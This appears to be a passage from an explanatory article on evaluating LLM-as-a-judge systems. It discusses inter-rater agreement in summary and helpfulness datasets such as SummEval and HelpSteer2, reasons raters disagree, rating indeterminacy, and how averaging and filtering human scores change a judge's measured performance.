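SummEval's criteria may be harder to apply than its experts' final scores suggest. For *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected ratings of news summaries in eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Yoruba. In earlier experiments, they had asked raters to use all four SummEval criteria, and agreement was about 0. They concluded that raters had trouble telling the criteria apart.

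They kept only two criteria for the main study: coherence (including grammar and readability) and completeness (how well the summary covers the article's main ideas). They call completeness "consistency" when discussing the study's limitations. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 4. Alpha averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness, but varied widely between languages. For coherence, it ranged from 0.32 in Arabic and Turkish to 0.71 in Hebrew.

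Agreement may have risen because the summaries varied more in quality, rather than because two criteria were dropped. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the summaries, and in an earlier round of data collection the scores were too close together. For the main study, Mondshine and colleagues damaged a third of the summaries, for example by reordering sentences or replacing names. The wider range of quality would raise alpha even if raters understood the criteria no better than before.

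The paper gives no details of the experiments with four criteria, such as how many summaries or raters they involved, so they are weak evidence against SummEval's own scores. SummEval's experts all had experience with summarisation and could revise their scores where they disagreed most. The result is more relevant to anyone who wants to reuse the criteria, because with crowd workers and summaries by modern language models, the human scores could be nearly all noise, and the ceiling would then be close to 0.

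Even for the two criteria, disagreement among the human raters did not explain the judge's poor results. The alphas imply ceilings of 0.82 and 0.85 on a judge's correlation with the human scores, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's correlations were only 0.03 to 0.16, depending on the criterion and type of language. Gemini had also written half of the summaries it judged.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

HelpSteer2's filters and SummEval's second round both treat large disagreements mainly as mistakes. Wang and colleagues found in early tests that agreement between raters was crucial for training. Noisy ratings can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a higher score.

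The kappa for coherence in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.169 to 0.387 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and checked the ratings more strictly, which suggests that at least some raters had misunderstood the task or worked carelessly. But clearer guidelines can also raise agreement by setting a shared standard for matters of taste. If the guidelines specify how much repetition is acceptable, raters will give more similar scores even if they still privately disagree about it.

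#### What people disagreed about in HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreement reflects real differences between people. Three of them had also worked on HelpSteer2. They used its unfiltered ratings, including samples left out of the published dataset, to work out which of a prompt's two responses each rater had scored higher for helpfulness.

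Raters preferred different responses in 24% of about 12,000 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. In 15%, at least one person strongly preferred each response, with a gap of two points or more. The kappa for these preferences was 0.389. To find out why raters disagreed, three of the authors read 50 of the disputed pairs and labelled each with one or more reasons.

| Possible cause | Share of disputed pairs |
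|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% |
| Refusals | 8% |

For example, one prompt asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, and raters could reasonably prefer either.

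These percentages are uncertain. With 50 pairs, the margin of error for verbosity is about 14 percentage points, and the authors agreed only moderately on the labels (alpha was 0.62). They also inferred the reasons from the texts. Many pairs differ in length even when people agree about them, so a difference in length may not have caused a dispute. Errors can also cause disagreement because some raters miss them, which supports the other view.

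Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the distribution of raters' scores on the five-point scale, then tested whether it could tell strongly disputed pairs from the others. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, it reached 0.65, while models that predicted a single score were just below 0.5. This suggests that the disagreement isn't purely random, since random disagreement couldn't be predicted from the text. It doesn't necessarily reflect differences in taste, though, because people may also make more mistakes on difficult texts.

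The judge they tested did not recognise disputed pairs. It could call a tie, but it chose a winner in 65.0% of strongly disputed pairs and 64.6% of pairs where people agreed on a winner. When the human label is a majority vote, such a judge is marked correct for matching the majority, even if the majority is a single vote.

#### When more than one score is reasonable

People can also give different scores without disagreeing. Suppose two raters both think a response deserves either a 3 or a 4 for coherence. The form allows only one answer, so one enters a 3 and the other a 4. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They recommend having raters mark every score they consider reasonable.

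In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, the usual method of validation could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by the proposed method. This happens when more than one score is acceptable and people and judges choose differently. If raters who are torn between a 3 and a 4 usually choose the 4 and a judge usually chooses the 3, the judge appears to be wrong even though its score is acceptable.

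An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows that the choice of judge can depend on information that ordinary ratings do not contain. It tested five judges on whether online comments were toxic. The data did not show what share of the people who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. The usual method always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best choice if the share was 20% or less. At 30%, Sonnet matched human decisions on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

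In the same paper's simulations, these forced choices usually affected which judge ranked best more than raters' careless mistakes did. Careless mistakes lower every judge's result, but forced choices can favour one judge over another. Using three ratings per text instead of one helped more than changing the measure of agreement.

### What averaging and filtering do to a judge's score

Averaging brings the human score closer to the true one if disagreement is random error, but if it reflects taste, the average may match no rater's opinion. Suppose half the raters want a short answer and give a long response a 2 for helpfulness, while the other half want detail and give it a 4. A judge that shares either group's taste is a point off the average of 3, while a judge that gives every response a 3 matches it exactly. The ceiling still applies, but the "true score" is then only the average opinion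 of the kind of people who did the rating.

Elangovan and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with three texts.

| Text | Human scores | Median | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Judge A always gives a score that at least one person gave, and judge B never does. Yet judge A's Spearman correlation with the median human scores is 0, while judge B's is 0.87. Elangovan and colleagues propose an additional measure that groups texts by their median human score and compares how often people and the judge used each score within a group. Judge A does better on this measure, with 0.56 against judge B's 0.65 (lower is better). Judge B would still be more useful for picking out the best text, so the new measure can't replace correlation.

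Filtering can remove a minority opinion. If five HelpSteer2 raters gave a response 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 for helpfulness, its published score would be 4, although the average of all five is 2.8. A judge that gave the response a 3 would be 1 point from the published score but only 0.2 from the average. The published score is better if the two low ratings were mistakes, but if those two raters really found the response unhelpful, it makes the judge look less accurate than it is.

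Removing whole responses that annotators disagreed on usually raises a judge's score, because the human ratings for those responses are the hardest to match. The difference can be large, as with Mistral's correlations of 0.71 and 0.42 for relevance, though HelpSteer2's last filter removed only about 10% of samples. A judge's score on the published dataset may therefore overstate how well it would do on ordinary responses.

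Zhang and colleagues have released the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, so researchers can check this by scoring a judge separately on the responses the raters agreed on and those they disputed. Researchers can also use the individual ratings to run AltRA-Test, which tests whether a judge could replace a rater.
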